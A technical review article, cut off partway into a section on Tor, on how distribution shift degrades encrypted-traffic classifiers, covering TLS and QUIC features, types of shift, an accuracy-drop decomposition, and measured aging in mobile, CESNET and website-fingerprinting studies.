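# Distribution shift in encrypted-traffic classifiers: how protocol changes and obfuscation degrade models trained on packet features

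## What does a traffic classifier see, and what does it mean for its data to shift?

Encrypted-traffic classification means working out what a network connection carries, such as a video service, a messaging app or a particular website, without decrypting it. Encryption hides the contents of a connection but leaves visible each packet's length, direction and timing, along with some header fields and opening messages. Machine-learning models can often recognize the service from these features alone. Such a model learns from traffic recorded at one time, in one place, with one set of software. Protocols, servers, apps and networks keep changing, and the model makes more mistakes once live traffic stops resembling the recording. This mismatch is called distribution shift.

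Traffic classification predates widespread encryption. Rezaei and Liu (2018), in *Deep Learning for Encrypted Traffic Classification*, trace it back to port numbers, which became less useful as applications began using unregistered ports or well-known ports assigned to other services. Operators then searched packets for keywords, which works only on unencrypted traffic. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Drift-oriented Self-evolving Encrypted Traffic Application Classification for Actual Network Environment*, put the encrypted share of traffic on large backbone networks above 95 percent, so keyword search now works on very little of it. Classifiers therefore began to use statistics of packet sizes and timing, and later deep neural networks that learn their own features.

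Three tasks recur in the research. Service classification sorts connections by type of service or activity, such as streaming, browsing or video calls. App identification names the program, often a phone app, that opened the connection. Website fingerprinting identifies the site a user visited from the pattern of encrypted packets in the page load. Internet providers want service and app labels so they can prioritize traffic, plan capacity and bill customers, and security teams want them to spot malware and intrusions. *SoK* (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues, 2025) adds lawful interception to these uses. Researchers mostly study website fingerprinting, by contrast, as an attack by somebody who can watch a user's line but cannot break the encryption.

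Classifiers also differ in how soon they must decide. A router that prioritizes video calls has to classify a connection within its first few packets, or few tens of packets, while a billing system can wait for the connection to end.

The usual unit of analysis is the flow, which consists of all the packets that two endpoints exchange under one combination of source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol. Wickramasinghe and colleagues instead count each direction as a separate flow and call the pair a session. Because a page load may open several flows at once, Li, Meng and colleagues (2026) keep all the connections of one visit together in *The Colossus with Feet of Clay*, a study of website fingerprinting.

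### One connection, packet by packet

The TLS protocol encrypts most web traffic. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026) defines its current version, 1.3. *The Illustrated TLS 1.3 Connection*, a web tutorial, shows the bytes of a very small connection in which the client sends "ping", the server answers "pong", and the client disconnects. The tutorial's byte counts let a reader follow the exchange as an observer on the line would.

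A TCP connection opens with three short packets. They carry no content, but an observer can read both IP addresses and both port numbers from them and estimate the round-trip time from the gaps between them.

The client then sends its ClientHello, the message that starts the handshake. In this example it is 253 bytes long, all of them readable. The message lists the encryption methods and protocol versions that the client supports, offers a 32-byte public key (post-quantum key exchange needs a far larger one), and names the server it wants, example.ulfheim.net, in a field called Server Name Indication, or SNI. A server that hosts many sites behind one address needs that name to know which certificate to send. An observer who can read the name has little left to infer. Researchers commonly use the SNI to label their training data. Careful ones then remove it from the model's input, because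 a newer extension, Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), hides it.

The server replies with a burst of records, the blocks that TLS packs its data into. The first is the ServerHello, 127 readable bytes that include the server's choice of encryption method and its public key. TLS 1.3 encrypts everything after that, including the rest of the handshake. The observer next sees a 6-byte leftover from older versions of TLS, then encrypted records of 28, 840, 286 and 74 bytes. Each begins with a readable five-byte header that gives the record's type and length. Only the length is useful, because TLS 1.3 marks every encrypted record as application data. The 840-byte record holds the server's certificate, and a site with a longer certificate would produce a longer record. The whole burst comes to 1,361 bytes.

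The client finishes the handshake with 80 bytes and sends its "ping" in a 26-byte record: four bytes for the content, one for the type, 16 for an authentication tag and five for the header. The server sends two 239-byte tickets, for resuming the session later, and then "pong", which also takes 26 bytes. An observer on the line therefore cannot tell "ping" from "pong", but can tell either from a photograph, which takes far more bytes. Rescorla writes in the standard that TLS "does not hide the length of the data it transmits". Endpoints may pad their records to obscure the sizes, but the standard does not specify when or how much to pad.

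Packet sizes can differ from record sizes because TLS hands TCP a stream of bytes, which TCP cuts into segments no longer than a set limit, typically about 1,460 bytes on ordinary links. The server's 1,361 bytes fit into one segment. But the tutorial uses a single certificate to keep its example small, and servers on the open web commonly send a chain of two or more. If the chain added 2,000 bytes, TCP would deliver the 3,361 bytes as segments of 1,460, 1,460 and 441, and every later packet would come two places later in the sequence, even though the page and the user's behavior had not changed.

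QUIC, which carries HTTP/3 over UDP and replaces TLS over TCP for much web traffic, exposes less to an observer. *Manageability of the QUIC Transport Protocol* (Kühlewind and Trammell, 2022) describes what remains visible. The client encrypts its opening packets with keys that anyone on the path can derive from a published constant and a readable header field, so an observer can still read the ClientHello and its SNI. A datagram that holds such a packet must carry at least 1,200 bytes, and the client usually pads to reach that size, so ClientHellos of 253 and 600 bytes can produce datagrams of the same length. After the handshake, QUIC's headers expose little more than a connection identifier and a bit for measuring round-trip time. QUIC also encrypts its packet numbers, whereas TCP leaves sequence numbers and acknowledgments readable. Datagram lengths, directions and timing remain visible.

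### From packets to model inputs

Li and colleagues write the record of one visit as X = (L, D, T, P): the packet lengths, the packet directions, the timestamps or gaps between packets, and a selection of bytes from the packets themselves. Take the ping connection, count only TLS bytes, leave out bare acknowledgments and assume that each burst travels as one packet. With plus for client to server and minus for server to client, L and D together are:

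+253, −1361, +80, +26, −478, −26

The oldest family of models reduces a flow to summary statistics, such as the number of packets, total bytes, duration, and the average and spread of the packet lengths and the gaps between packets. These are the inputs to a decision tree, a random forest (which combines the votes of many trees) or a support vector machine (which fits the boundary that best separates the classes). CUMUL, a website-fingerprinting method in this family, also uses samples of the running total of signed packet lengths. For the sequence above, the running total is 253, −1108, −1028, −1002, −1480, −1506. Rezaei and Liu consider statistics for the entire flow suitable only for offline work, because most of the flow must pass before they can be computed.

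Convolutional networks take the packet sequence itself as input. They slide short filters along it, each responding to a local pattern, such as one packet out and three full-size packets back, and further layers combine those responses into larger patterns. The DF model uses packet directions, and Tik-Tok adds timing. In many of the studies that Rezaei and Liu review, the first 20 packets or fewer were enough for reasonable accuracy.

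Pre-trained transformers take packet bytes as input. ET-BERT uses 128 bytes from each of the first five packets, and YaTC uses 80 header bytes and 240 payload bytes from each. Both train first on a large body of unlabeled traffic, for instance by reconstructing hidden pieces of it, and then on a smaller labeled set. In principle, a model can learn almost nothing from encrypted bytes because, as Wickramasinghe and colleagues point out, the length of a TLS 1.3 ciphertext is its only learnable property. The useful information has to come from headers, readable handshake messages and lengths. Some of those fields are shortcuts, which predict the label only because of how somebody collected or split the dataset.

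The longer certificate chain reaches each family by a different route.

| Input | Usual model | Examples | Effect of 2,000 more certificate bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow statistics | Trees, support vector machines | CUMUL | Byte totals rise, and the running total sits 2,000 lower for the rest of the connection |
| Packet sequence | Convolutional networks | DF, Tik-Tok | Two more incoming packets appear, and everything after them moves back two places |
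| Raw bytes | Pre-trained transformers | ET-BERT, YaTC | Handshake packets fill the five-packet window, and "ping" falls outside it |

Researchers pair certain inputs with certain models more out of habit than necessity. In *ProtoTab*, Huang, Li and Yang (2026) lay out the first 20 packets of a flow as a table, with one row per packet and one column per header field or time gap, and feed it to both boosted decision trees and a transformer. They stop at 20 packets because these usually cover the handshake and the first burst of application data, and because many uses require a result before more packets arrive.

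### What counts as a shift

Let x be the packet features of a flow and y its label. Traffic has a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of features and label. Let S be the training traffic (the source) and T the traffic the model later classifies (the target). Distribution shift means that P_S(x, y) ≠ P_T(x, y). *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition for language models, and the same definition applies to packets.

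The joint distribution factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y), and the textbook kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, long, heavy flows become more common if subscribers to a video service buy bigger screens. A flow of that shape is as likely as before to come from the video service, but the model receives more of them, possibly in a range where it had few training examples.

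Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. Suppose video calls and file backups are equally likely to produce a certain flow shape, and backups are twice as common as calls. The best guess for that shape is "backup". If an office then sends everyone home to work and calls become three times as common as backups, the best guess becomes "call", even though each app's traffic looks the same as before.

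Concept shift is a change in P(y | x). In the simplest case, the same features come to indicate a different label. For example, site A may once have been the only site whose server opened with 1,361 bytes. If A renews its certificate and the size of its opening changes, while B installs a certificate that brings its own opening to 1,361 bytes, a model trained earlier will label B's traffic as A's.

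Real changes seldom involve only one kind of shift. A protocol revision tends to move x into a region where the training data had no flows. Asking whether P(y | x) changed there is close to meaningless, because the training data never determined it in that region.

"Data drift" and "concept drift" have no settled meaning in traffic research, and different authors can use either term for the same change. Chen and colleagues, for instance, use "concept drift" when new samples of an application no longer match the features of its older samples. That is a change in P(x | y), which may or may not alter P(y | x). It is therefore safer to rely on what an experiment varied than on the term used for it. "Drift" on its own is most useful for shift that arises over time, since shift can also exist between two networks measured on the same afternoon.

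As for where shift comes from, Li and colleagues sort the sources into six.

- **Time.** Pages change their content, hosting companies reconfigure servers, and the third parties that supply advertisements and scripts come and go.
- **Network.** Routes, loss and bandwidth vary between places, and so does the view. Rezaei and Liu note that a capture point in the core of a provider's network may catch only one direction of a flow, that merging traffic distorts the gaps between packets, and that a tunnel or proxy can alter packet lengths.
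- **Client.** Browsers, operating systems, TLS libraries and caches all leave marks. Rezaei and Liu cite an earlier study in which accuracy fell by as much as 26 percent when the operating system or vendor differed between training and test data.
- **Application.** Developers release new versions and move functions between servers. Chen and colleagues, who watched encrypted traffic at the border of a provincial backbone network in China, regard this as the main reason that classifiers fail quickly in practice.
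- **Data pipeline.** Researchers can shift their own data without anything changing on the wire, by cutting, labeling, cleaning or truncating captures differently. Even the removal of retransmitted packets improved results in some studies and made no difference in others.
- **Protocol.** New TLS or QUIC versions, new extensions and new key-exchange methods change the packets while site, user and network stay the same. Chen and colleagues give the example of HTTP/2, which interleaves several requests in one connection and so blurs features computed over the flow.

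In real traffic, these shifts occur together. By the time a model fails after six months, page content, browser versions and some protocols have usually changed, and we can't tell from the error rate alone how much each change contributed. Protocol drift is the easiest to isolate, because an experimenter can switch one browser setting on and off between visits from the same machine, as Li and colleagues did for post-quantum key exchange.

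### Splitting an accuracy drop in two

Whatever causes the shift, accuracy may drop because the old model is out of date, in which case training on new traffic restores it. It may also drop because the new traffic carries less information about its origin, and then retraining with the same features cannot restore it.

Write A(S→T) for the accuracy of a model trained on S and tested on T. The matched accuracies are A(S→S) and A(T→T), and A(S→T) is the transfer accuracy. An operator who deploys a model notices the drop A(S→S) − A(S→T). Subtract A(T→T) from that and add it back, and the drop falls into two parts:

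A(S→S) − A(S→T) = [A(S→S) − A(T→T)] + [A(T→T) − A(S→T)]

The first bracket is the loss of information, which is how much worse a model does on the new traffic even after training on it. The second bracket is the loss from mismatch, which retraining removes. Calderon and colleagues derive the same identity under other names.

Suppose a model scores 95 percent on traffic from spring and 60 percent on traffic from autumn, a drop of 35 points. If a new model trained on autumn traffic reaches 93 percent, then 95 − 93 = 2 points of the drop come from loss of information and 93 − 60 = 33 points come from mismatch, and the remedy is to retrain. Now suppose the new model reaches only 65 percent, perhaps because the apps have begun to pad their packets. The original model's drop is still 35 points, but 30 of them now come from loss of information and 5 from mismatch, so retraining would recover only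 5 points.

Either part of the drop can be negative. Calderon and colleagues imagine a model that scores 90 in its original domain and 75 in a new one, where a model trained on the new domain scores only 70. The 15-point drop then splits into 20 points from the harder domain and −5 from the transfer. It would be odd to call the first model fragile when it beats the one trained on the new domain. Across more than 14,000 shifts between text domains, they found that a harder target domain could often explain a large drop.

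That result also shows why the name "loss of information" can mislead. The identity always holds arithmetically, but A(S→S) − A(T→T) includes anything that makes the new dataset harder to classify, whether or not encryption or padding has hidden something. Suppose the spring recording has 200 visits per website and the autumn one only 20, because collection is slow. The autumn model may reach only 80 percent because it has too few examples, and the identity would then count 15 points as lost information even though the packets carry as much as before. An autumn set with twice as many websites to choose from would have a similar effect.

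*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts in images, text and other data, illustrates the same problem with photographs of wheat fields. If wheat grows more densely in North America than in Europe, a detector will score lower on the North American photographs even when it has trained on them, so comparing its scores on the two regions overstates the harm from the shift. The cleanest remedy is to train one model on S and another on T, with training sets of equal size, and compare them on the same target data. None of the *WILDS* datasets had enough target data for that. Where possible, *WILDS* instead trained a model on a mixture of both distributions and tested it on the target alone, which may understate A(T→T) because one model has to fit both distributions.

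Traffic researchers have an advantage because they can often record more data. Li and colleagues collected 120 visits to each of 195 websites under the old key exchange and another 120 to each under the new one, so neither dataset size nor the choice of websites can explain a gap between the two. Datasets collected months or years apart are rarely matched this closely.

A(T→T) depends on the model as well as the traffic, and better data collection does not change this. Huang and colleagues gave several models the same header fields and timing from a set of TLS 1.3 connections to 41 websites, with addresses and server names removed. They scored the models by macro-F1, which balances precision and recall for each class and then averages the classes equally. The best of the byte-reading models they had pre-trained on the same traffic reached 62.6 percent, boosted trees on the table of fields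 reached 71.2 percent, and their own transformer reached 89.3 percent. Anyone who tested only the byte-reading models would have greatly underestimated how much information the traffic held. When retraining fails to restore accuracy, we can safely conclude only that this model could not extract the information from these features, and another model still might.

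## How much accuracy do web and app classifiers lose over months and years?

Published losses range from zero over three weeks to more than 40 points over two years. Much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers recorded the traffic and which weeks they tested, so the set-ups matter as much as the scores when comparing studies.

### Two years on a mobile network

The two-year figure comes from *Deep learning for encrypted traffic classification in the face of data drift* (Malekghaini, Akbari and colleagues, 2023), which used five captures of TLS traffic from a large provider's mobile network. Each capture lasted one to two hours, and they date from July 2019, September 2020, and April, May and June 2021. The researchers labeled flows by their SNI, which matched a known service for only 14 to 22 percent of them. This left 17,500 to 119,800 labeled flows per capture, in eight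 classes: chat, download, games, mail, search, social, streaming and web.

The classifier has three parts, which the team also trained separately. A convolutional network reads header bytes from the first three packets of the handshake. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, reads packet sizes, directions and gaps. The third part uses 77 flow statistics, but it reached only 43.8 percent on the 2019 traffic, and the team set it aside. On a held-out fifth of the July 2019 capture, the handshake model scored 94.8 percent and the packet-sequence model 86.3 percent. This test was very favorable to the models because the held-out flows came from the same hour or two as the training data.

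The team then ran both models on the later captures without retraining. They lost this many points:

| Tested on | Months after training | Handshake bytes | Packet sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 14 | 38.3 | 31.4 |
| April 2021 | 21 | 40.3 | 32.1 |
| May 2021 | 22 | 41.7 | 34.0 |
| June 2021 | 23 | 42.7 | 34.6 |

Most of both accuracy losses had occurred by the first test. Over the next nine months, one loss grew by only 4.4 points and the other by 3.2. These captures don't show whether accuracy fell gradually or suddenly during the first 14 months.

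A second experiment tested on June 2021 data and varied the training date, with every training set cut to the size of the smallest. The handshake model lost 43.9 points when its training data was 23 months old, 26.1 at nine months, 10.3 at two months and 7.2 at one month. The average loss per month was higher for shorter gaps, at 1.9 points for 23 months, 2.9 for nine, 5.2 for two and 7.2 for one. Part of the reason is probably that two recordings this short differ in ways unrelated to age, such as the time of day and who happened to be online, which lowers accuracy even when the gap is only a month.

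The size of the training set also matters. *Data Drift in DL*, the earlier conference paper by Malekghaini, Akbari and colleagues, ran the same comparison without making the training sets the same size. The handshake model's losses were close to those in the journal study, at 42.7, 25.3, 11.5 and 7.4 points. But a rival convolutional network, which reads the first 256 bytes of each of the first six packets in a flow, lost 64.1 points over two years in the conference paper and 49.6 in the journal study. This 14.5-point difference suggests that such losses do not depend on the traffic alone.

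The averages also hide large differences between classes. After two years, the handshake model recognized 22 percent of streaming flows and 16 percent of download flows, down from 93 and 95 percent. It labeled about half of each as web, which was a large class in the training data and seems to have become the model's default label for uncertain cases. The rival network did worse, recognizing 1.7 percent of streaming flows and 6.2 percent of games flows. Accuracy on search, social and web fell much less.

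Allowing the handshake model three guesses instead of one recovered some of the misclassified flows. The right class was among the three for 77 percent of download flows but only 58 percent of mail flows, which suggests that mail traffic had moved much further from its old pattern. Games lost about as much accuracy in two months as in two years. The class is made up of many small titles with no dominant one, and the team suspects that the games and their underlying protocols change constantly. When the team sorted flows by app instead of by service, the two-year-old model misclassified every WhatsApp flow but still recognized Facebook and Instagram fairly well.

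### How much retraining would recover

The team also trained new models on the June 2021 capture, so we can separate how much of the two-year drop comes from less information in the newer traffic and how much from its mismatch with the old training data.

| Input | 2019 model on 2019 traffic | 2019 model on June 2021 traffic | 2021 model on June 2021 traffic | Loss of information | Loss from mismatch |
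|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handshake bytes | 94.8 | 52.1 | 85.8 | 9.0 | 33.7 |
| Packet sequence | 86.3 | 51.7 | 85.9 | 0.4 | 34.2 |

For the handshake model, then, retraining recovers 33.7 of the 42.7 points. For the packet-sequence model it recovers practically everything.

The old handshake and packet-sequence models both ended up at about 52 percent, and both lost about 34 points to mismatch. The handshake model fell further because it started higher, and retraining did not restore its extra loss. Malekghaini and colleagues conclude that packet sequences resist drift better than handshake bytes because the sequence model lost fewer points, but these results suggest that neither input would have been the better choice for a model left two years without an update.

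Sample size does not explain much of the 9-point loss of information. The 2019 capture had more than twice as many labeled flows as the June 2021 one, and more examples usually produce a better model. To test whether this caused the gap, the team shrank the 2019 set to the sizes of the April and May 2021 sets. The handshake model still scored 8 to 10 points higher on the 2019 traffic.

One very low score in the study came from a training failure rather than drift. When the team trained and tested the packet-sequence model on the April 2021 capture, it scored 11 percent, slightly worse than guessing among eight classes. Under the identity, that score gives a 75-point loss of information and a loss from mismatch of −43 points, since the stale 2019 model scored 54 percent on the same traffic. The team checked the run pass by pass and found that the model was giving every flow the same label.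 They cut the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights, to a tenth of its value and added a layer that skips empty positions in the packet sequence. Accuracy rose to 88.3 percent, and a further adjustment raised it to 90.1 percent, higher than the original model's accuracy in 2019. An operator who had seen only the 11 percent might have concluded that packet sequences no longer carried any information.

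### Did the end of SPDY cause the loss?

Malekghaini and colleagues say handshakes became harder to classify because HTTP/2 replaced SPDY, another protocol for loading web pages. They cite adoption figures in which SPDY fell by 83.3 percent between 2019 and 2021 while HTTP/2 rose by 53.5 percent.

Their evidence comes from the ClientHello's ALPN field, which lists the application protocols the client can use. Among flows that listed HTTP/1 or HTTP/2, a freshly trained handshake model scored above 91 percent in every period. Among flows with no ALPN value, it scored 93.2 percent in 2019, 80.7 percent in 2020 and 81.1 percent in 2021. Nearly all of the lost information is therefore in flows with no ALPN value. Only the July 2019 capture had flows that listed SPDY, and the team infers that many of that capture's flows with no ALPN value also used SPDY, which made them easy to classify.

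That is a weak correlation. Flows with no ALPN value, whose protocol is unknown, made up 62 percent of the 2019 capture and 77 percent of the 2021 ones. The share of flows with an HTTP/2 ALPN value fell from 12 to 9 percent in the captures, even though HTTP/2 rose in the adoption figures. Each capture covers only an hour or two of traffic, so even the 2019 mix of protocols may have been specific to that afternoon.

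The team argues that SPDY leaks more information because of how it compresses headers, but a client sends those headers after the handshake, and this model reads only handshake packets. The spread of TLS 1.3, which encrypts the server's certificate, is at least as plausible a cause. It would remove information from the handshake bytes and leave packet sizes mostly intact, which fits their respective losses of 9.0 and 0.4 points. The cause can't be determined from these captures either.

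Even if the SPDY explanation is right, it covers only the smaller part of the drop. Every model in the ALPN comparison was trained and tested on the same period, so the comparison can help explain the 9 points of lost information but not the 34 points of mismatch. A better test would run the 2019 model on 2021 traffic and score it separately on HTTP/1, HTTP/2 and unnamed flows.

### Elapsed time, or new phones and new apps?

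Many things change at once in captures from a live network. Taylor, Spolaor and colleagues (2017) had much more control in *Robust Smartphone App Identification Via Encrypted Network Traffic Analysis* because they generated the traffic themselves. They installed 110 popular free Android apps on a phone and ran a script that tapped and swiped at random in each app for 30 minutes. Their system, AppScanner, computes 54 packet-length statistics for each short burst of traffic to one destination and feeds the 40 most useful to a random forest.

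Six months later they recorded the apps again on the same phone and on a different one with a newer version of Android, using both the old and the latest versions of the apps on each phone. They also trained on three quarters of each recording and tested on the remaining quarter. The loss from mismatch is the difference between that accuracy and the accuracy when the training and test data come from different recordings. The ranges cover tests with different sets of apps or different phones.

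| What differed between training and test | Matched accuracy on the test recording | Transfer accuracy | Loss from mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 66.4 | 40.5 | 25.9 |
| Phone and Android version | 68.2–69.7 | 37.2–39.0 | 30.6–32.4 |
| App versions | 66.7–68.2 | 30.4–32.8 | 33.9–37.8 |
| All of these | 68.2–69.6 | 19.0–19.4 | 49.2–50.2 |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that time matters least and app updates matter more. The mismatch column supports this ranking, but it depends on the baseline. Measured from the original model's matched accuracy, as an operator would experience it, accuracy fell 33.0 points after six months and only 27 to 30 points after a change of phone. The two measures differ because even a freshly trained model was less accurate on the old apps six months later, at 66.4 percent, down from 73.5.

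It is also odd that accuracy fell 26 points from mismatch with the same apps on the same phone, since the software had not changed. Changes in what the servers sent over the six months surely account for some of the drop. Some of it probably also comes from the random taps, which would exercise different functions in two recordings of one app even on the same day. The experiment has no same-day repeat on one phone to measure this effect. Matched accuracy is unaffected by it because the training and test flows come from a single session.

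The distinction between the effects of time and of new app versions matters less in everyday use than in the laboratory, because apps get updated over time. After six months, 45 of the team's 110 old apps would not start without an update.

The study's headline accuracy for AppScanner after six months is up to 96 percent, although the table lists 40.5 percent for the same test. The higher figure leaves out difficult traffic. Many apps share advertising libraries and so produce nearly identical flows. The improved system learns to mark these flows as ambiguous and excludes them from the score, which raises accuracy to 72.2 percent. It then labels only flows on which its confidence is at least 0.9, and 96 percent of those labels are correct. An app sends tens or hundreds of flows a minute, so a snooper who wants to know whether somebody has a certain app can ignore most of them, but a network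 operator may need a label for every flow.

### A full year, week by week

Neither study could show what happens between one recording and the next. Researchers now mostly study this with a dataset from CESNET, which runs the Czech national research and education network. About half a million people use the network, mainly at universities, hospitals and public offices. *CESNET-TLS-Year22* (Hynek, Luxemburk and colleagues, 2024) describes 507 million TLS flows from 180 web services, recorded at the edge of the network throughout 2022 and again labeled by SNI. For each flow, the dataset gives the size, direction and timing of the first 30 packets that carry data, along with histograms and totals for the whole connection. To keep the busiest services from dominating the data, the recording system first kept one in 15 of their flows and all the flows of the smaller services, then kept one in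 10 of the flows that remained.

Because the flows are ordered by date, they allow a fair test of aging. Luxemburk and Hynek (2023) warn in their paper on *DataZoo*, a software toolkit for working with the CESNET data, that many traffic studies shuffle their flows before splitting them into training and test sets. The model then trains on some traffic from the later months it is tested on, so its score shows no loss of accuracy over time.

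Hynek and colleagues trained a separate neural network on each week of the year and tested it on the weeks that followed. The models averaged 97.2 percent on traffic from their own week, 96.3 percent a week later and 90.5 percent by the eighth week. The high same-week average across the year shows that the services had not become much harder to tell apart, so nearly all of the 6.7-point loss must come from mismatch between the training traffic and later traffic. The handshake model on the mobile network lost more, 10 points in two months. The tests differ in too many ways to say why, but a week's traffic from a whole network is a steadier sample than an hour or two of traffic.

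Hynek and colleagues also run the network's monitoring system, so they could explain most of the larger drops. One came in week 6, when the network restored a direct link to a partner network after almost two months and Google's share of the traffic jumped. Smaller drops came at the start and end of the summer holidays, around the autumn holidays and before Christmas, when students and staff were away.

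The steepest drop of the year, in week 10, was mostly due to a change in how the traffic was recorded. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February, a surge of denial-of-service attacks overwhelmed the monitoring probes. On March 9 the operators installed new software that, among other changes, left retransmitted packets out of the recorded sequences. The same connection could then produce a different sequence, and models trained before the update did much worse after it. Hynek and colleagues advise treating weeks 1 to 9 and weeks 11 to 52 as separate datasets. Their eight-week average appears to include models whose test weeks spanned the update, so the decline caused by changes in the traffic was probably smaller than 6.7 points.

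*When Handshakes Go Dark* (Guan, Li et al., 2026) tested a new transformer on this dataset and its QUIC counterpart, *CESNET-QUIC22* (Luxemburk, Hynek et al., 2023), which was recorded on the same network over four weeks in November 2022. Neither dataset contains raw packets, so the transformer used only the lengths and directions of each flow's first 30 packets. Guan and colleagues selected ten services from each dataset, with 500 flows per service, then trained the transformer on one week and tested it on later weeks.

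On QUIC, macro-F1 fell from 85.3 to 81.0 percent after one week and to 75.1 percent after three. On TLS, it rose from 95.4 to 96.3 percent over three weeks, but a gain that small on so few flows is probably noise. The two tests covered different events, so they don't show that QUIC classifiers age faster. The TLS test ran from week 2 to week 5, just before the first big disturbance of the year. The QUIC test ran through a change to Google's server certificate, after which Luxemburk and Hynek report that two other models lost up to 14 percent between the second and third weeks. If Guan and colleagues had started the TLS test in week 4, it would have included the week 6 jump, and a start in week 8 would have included the week 10 update.

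They also tested the TLS model, trained in week 2, over nearly a year. Its macro-F1 fell to 87.4 percent after 16 weeks, 79.9 percent after 33 and 75.2 percent after 47, a total loss of 20.2 points. The monitoring software changed between training and the first of these tests, an arrangement Hynek and colleagues advise against, so an unknown part of the first 8 points lost comes from the software. The 12.2 points lost between weeks 18 and 49 are a cleaner measure of decline over time, because the recording method did not change in that way again.

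Even that may make classifiers look better than they generally are, since ten services are much easier to tell apart than 180. Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, describes classifiers on this dataset as losing tens of points of macro-F1 within months. In his or her own experiments, Abbasi avoids the software problem by discarding the first ten weeks, and repeats every test from three starting dates so that no single season decides the result. Abbasi also found that 177 of the 180 services appear in every week of the year, so the decay must come mostly from errors on services the models have already seen.

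### Why the losses come in steps

These results make more sense if a classifier loses accuracy only when particular things change. Suppose a model recognizes 20 equally busy services, and each has a 3 percent chance per month of an update that makes its flows unrecognizable. After a year the model should still recognize about 69 percent of the traffic (0.97 to the power of 12), and after two years 48 percent. It loses 31 points in the first year and 21 in the second, because fewer recognizable services are left to change. This may partly explain why the Waterloo models lost so much accuracy in their first 14 months and so little in the next nine.

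The smooth curve is an average over many hypothetical networks. On any one network, accuracy would hold steady for a while, drop 5 points, then hold steady again. Real drops vary more in size, because services are not equally busy and do not change independently. A company that replaces a certificate or a software library may alter dozens of services on the same day, and if those services carry a third of the traffic, a third of the labels could be wrong. Some drops also reverse, as the holiday dips on the Czech network did when the usual users came back online.

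Which flows are affected depends on the kind of change. App updates and new browser versions, which Li and colleagues list as sources of drift, don't follow a regular schedule. An app update can alter every flow from that app and none from other apps, while a new browser version can alter its users' visits to every site.

The measured loss can therefore depend on which weeks are used for testing. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) reports a test on the same four weeks of QUIC traffic that Guan and colleagues used when they saw a 10-point loss. The researchers trained on the earliest 70 percent and tested on the last six days, and macro-F1 rose from 76.8 to 79.1 percent. The earliest 70 percent reaches well into the third week, so their model had almost certainly trained on traffic from after the certificate change. Despite the rise, they withdrew their claim that the method resists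 drift until they can test it on a recording that spans months.

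## How quickly does website fingerprinting on Tor go out of date?

The studies of mobile and Czech traffic labeled flows by SNI, which an eavesdropper on Tor cannot read. Tor is a volunteer-run anonymity network that sends a user's traffic through three relays: a guard, a middle relay and an exit. The user's software adds a layer of encryption for each relay, so the guard's operator can see the user's address and the exit's operator can see the website, but neither can see both. A website-fingerprinting attacker tries to learn both by watching the user's connection to the guard or by running the guard.

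Tor also hides most of what packet lengths would reveal. It sends all data in cells padded to the same size, about 512 bytes, so a 26-byte "ping" and a 300-byte request would each fill one cell. As Rimmer, Preuveneers and colleagues (2017) recount in *Automated Website Fingerprinting through Deep Learning*, the first attack on Tor, in 2009, relied on how often each packet length occurred and was 3 percent accurate. Later attacks used bursts and packet order and passed 90 percent accuracy on lists of about 100 sites. Many models now represent each visit as a sequence of cell directions, and some add timing. The number of cells still reflects the amount of data, so adding a 50-kilobyte image to a page adds roughly 100 incoming cells.

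To get labeled examples, the attacker has to visit the sites. Rimmer's team began doing this in January 2017, using 240 copies of Tor Browser at once to load the homepages of 1,200 popular sites up to 3,000 times each, about 3.6 million visits in all. They worked through the sites in four groups of 300, spending about 14 days on each group. If the groups ran back to back, the visits to the first group were about six weeks old when the crawl ended.

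### The first measurements

Juarez and colleagues raised the problem of stale training data in *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (2014). Shusterman, David and Oren report in *Understanding and Addressing Concept Drift in Website Fingerprinting* that the Juarez team's classifier dropped to 50 percent accuracy on visits recorded ten days after the training data. Juarez's team warned that an attacker with a long list of sites might not finish collecting the data before it went out of date.

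Deep learning seemed to slow the decline. Rimmer and colleagues trained neural networks that find their own features and reached over 96 percent accuracy on 100 sites. They described the learned features as far more resilient to changing web content than hand-designed ones. According to Shusterman and colleagues, the networks' accuracy still fell by 25 percent over two months. The 2014 and 2017 figures come from different sites and different versions of Tor, so we can't tell how much of the improvement was due to the networks.

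### Changing pages or changing browsers?

Over two months, both the web pages and the browser change. Shusterman's team separated these effects by running two identical machines for 26 weeks. Each machine loaded 100 popular sites 100 times a week. One stayed on Chrome 92, and the other installed the newest version every week. The team did not use Tor, but they reduced each visit to at most 1,500 packet directions, which is close to what many Tor models receive.

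A neural network trained in the first week was over 94 percent accurate on that week's visits, but only 50 to 60 percent accurate on visits half a year later. When the team trained a new model from scratch every week, accuracy did not trend downward. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from the mismatch between the old training data and the newer traffic, and sites were still as identifiable from the later traffic as from the earlier traffic.

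Most of the mismatch came from page content. Even on the machine whose browser never changed, the old model lost about 0.98 points a week, measured by the slope of a fitted line, compared with 0.69 on the machine whose browser was updated. Browser updates are unlikely to have protected the model, and the difference may well be chance. A statistical test gave p = 0.021 against a threshold of 0.01, so it did not show that updates added to the drift in network traffic.

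They also tested the effect of the browser alone by loading the same sites with 16 versions of Chrome in under two weeks. Accuracy fell by 15 percent from version 92 to 93, and much less with later versions. Chrome 93 may have changed how the browser fetches pages. But the version 93 visits were probably also the first test visits to come from a different recording than the training visits. A second recording can lower accuracy by itself, as may have happened with the phone apps that Taylor and colleagues recorded twice. Recording Chrome 92 again would show how much of the drop came from the change of recording.

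These numbers apply only roughly to Tor, because Tor Browser uses Firefox's engine and Shusterman's team left it for future work. But changes to page content also affect Tor users.

### Six months at a Tor guard

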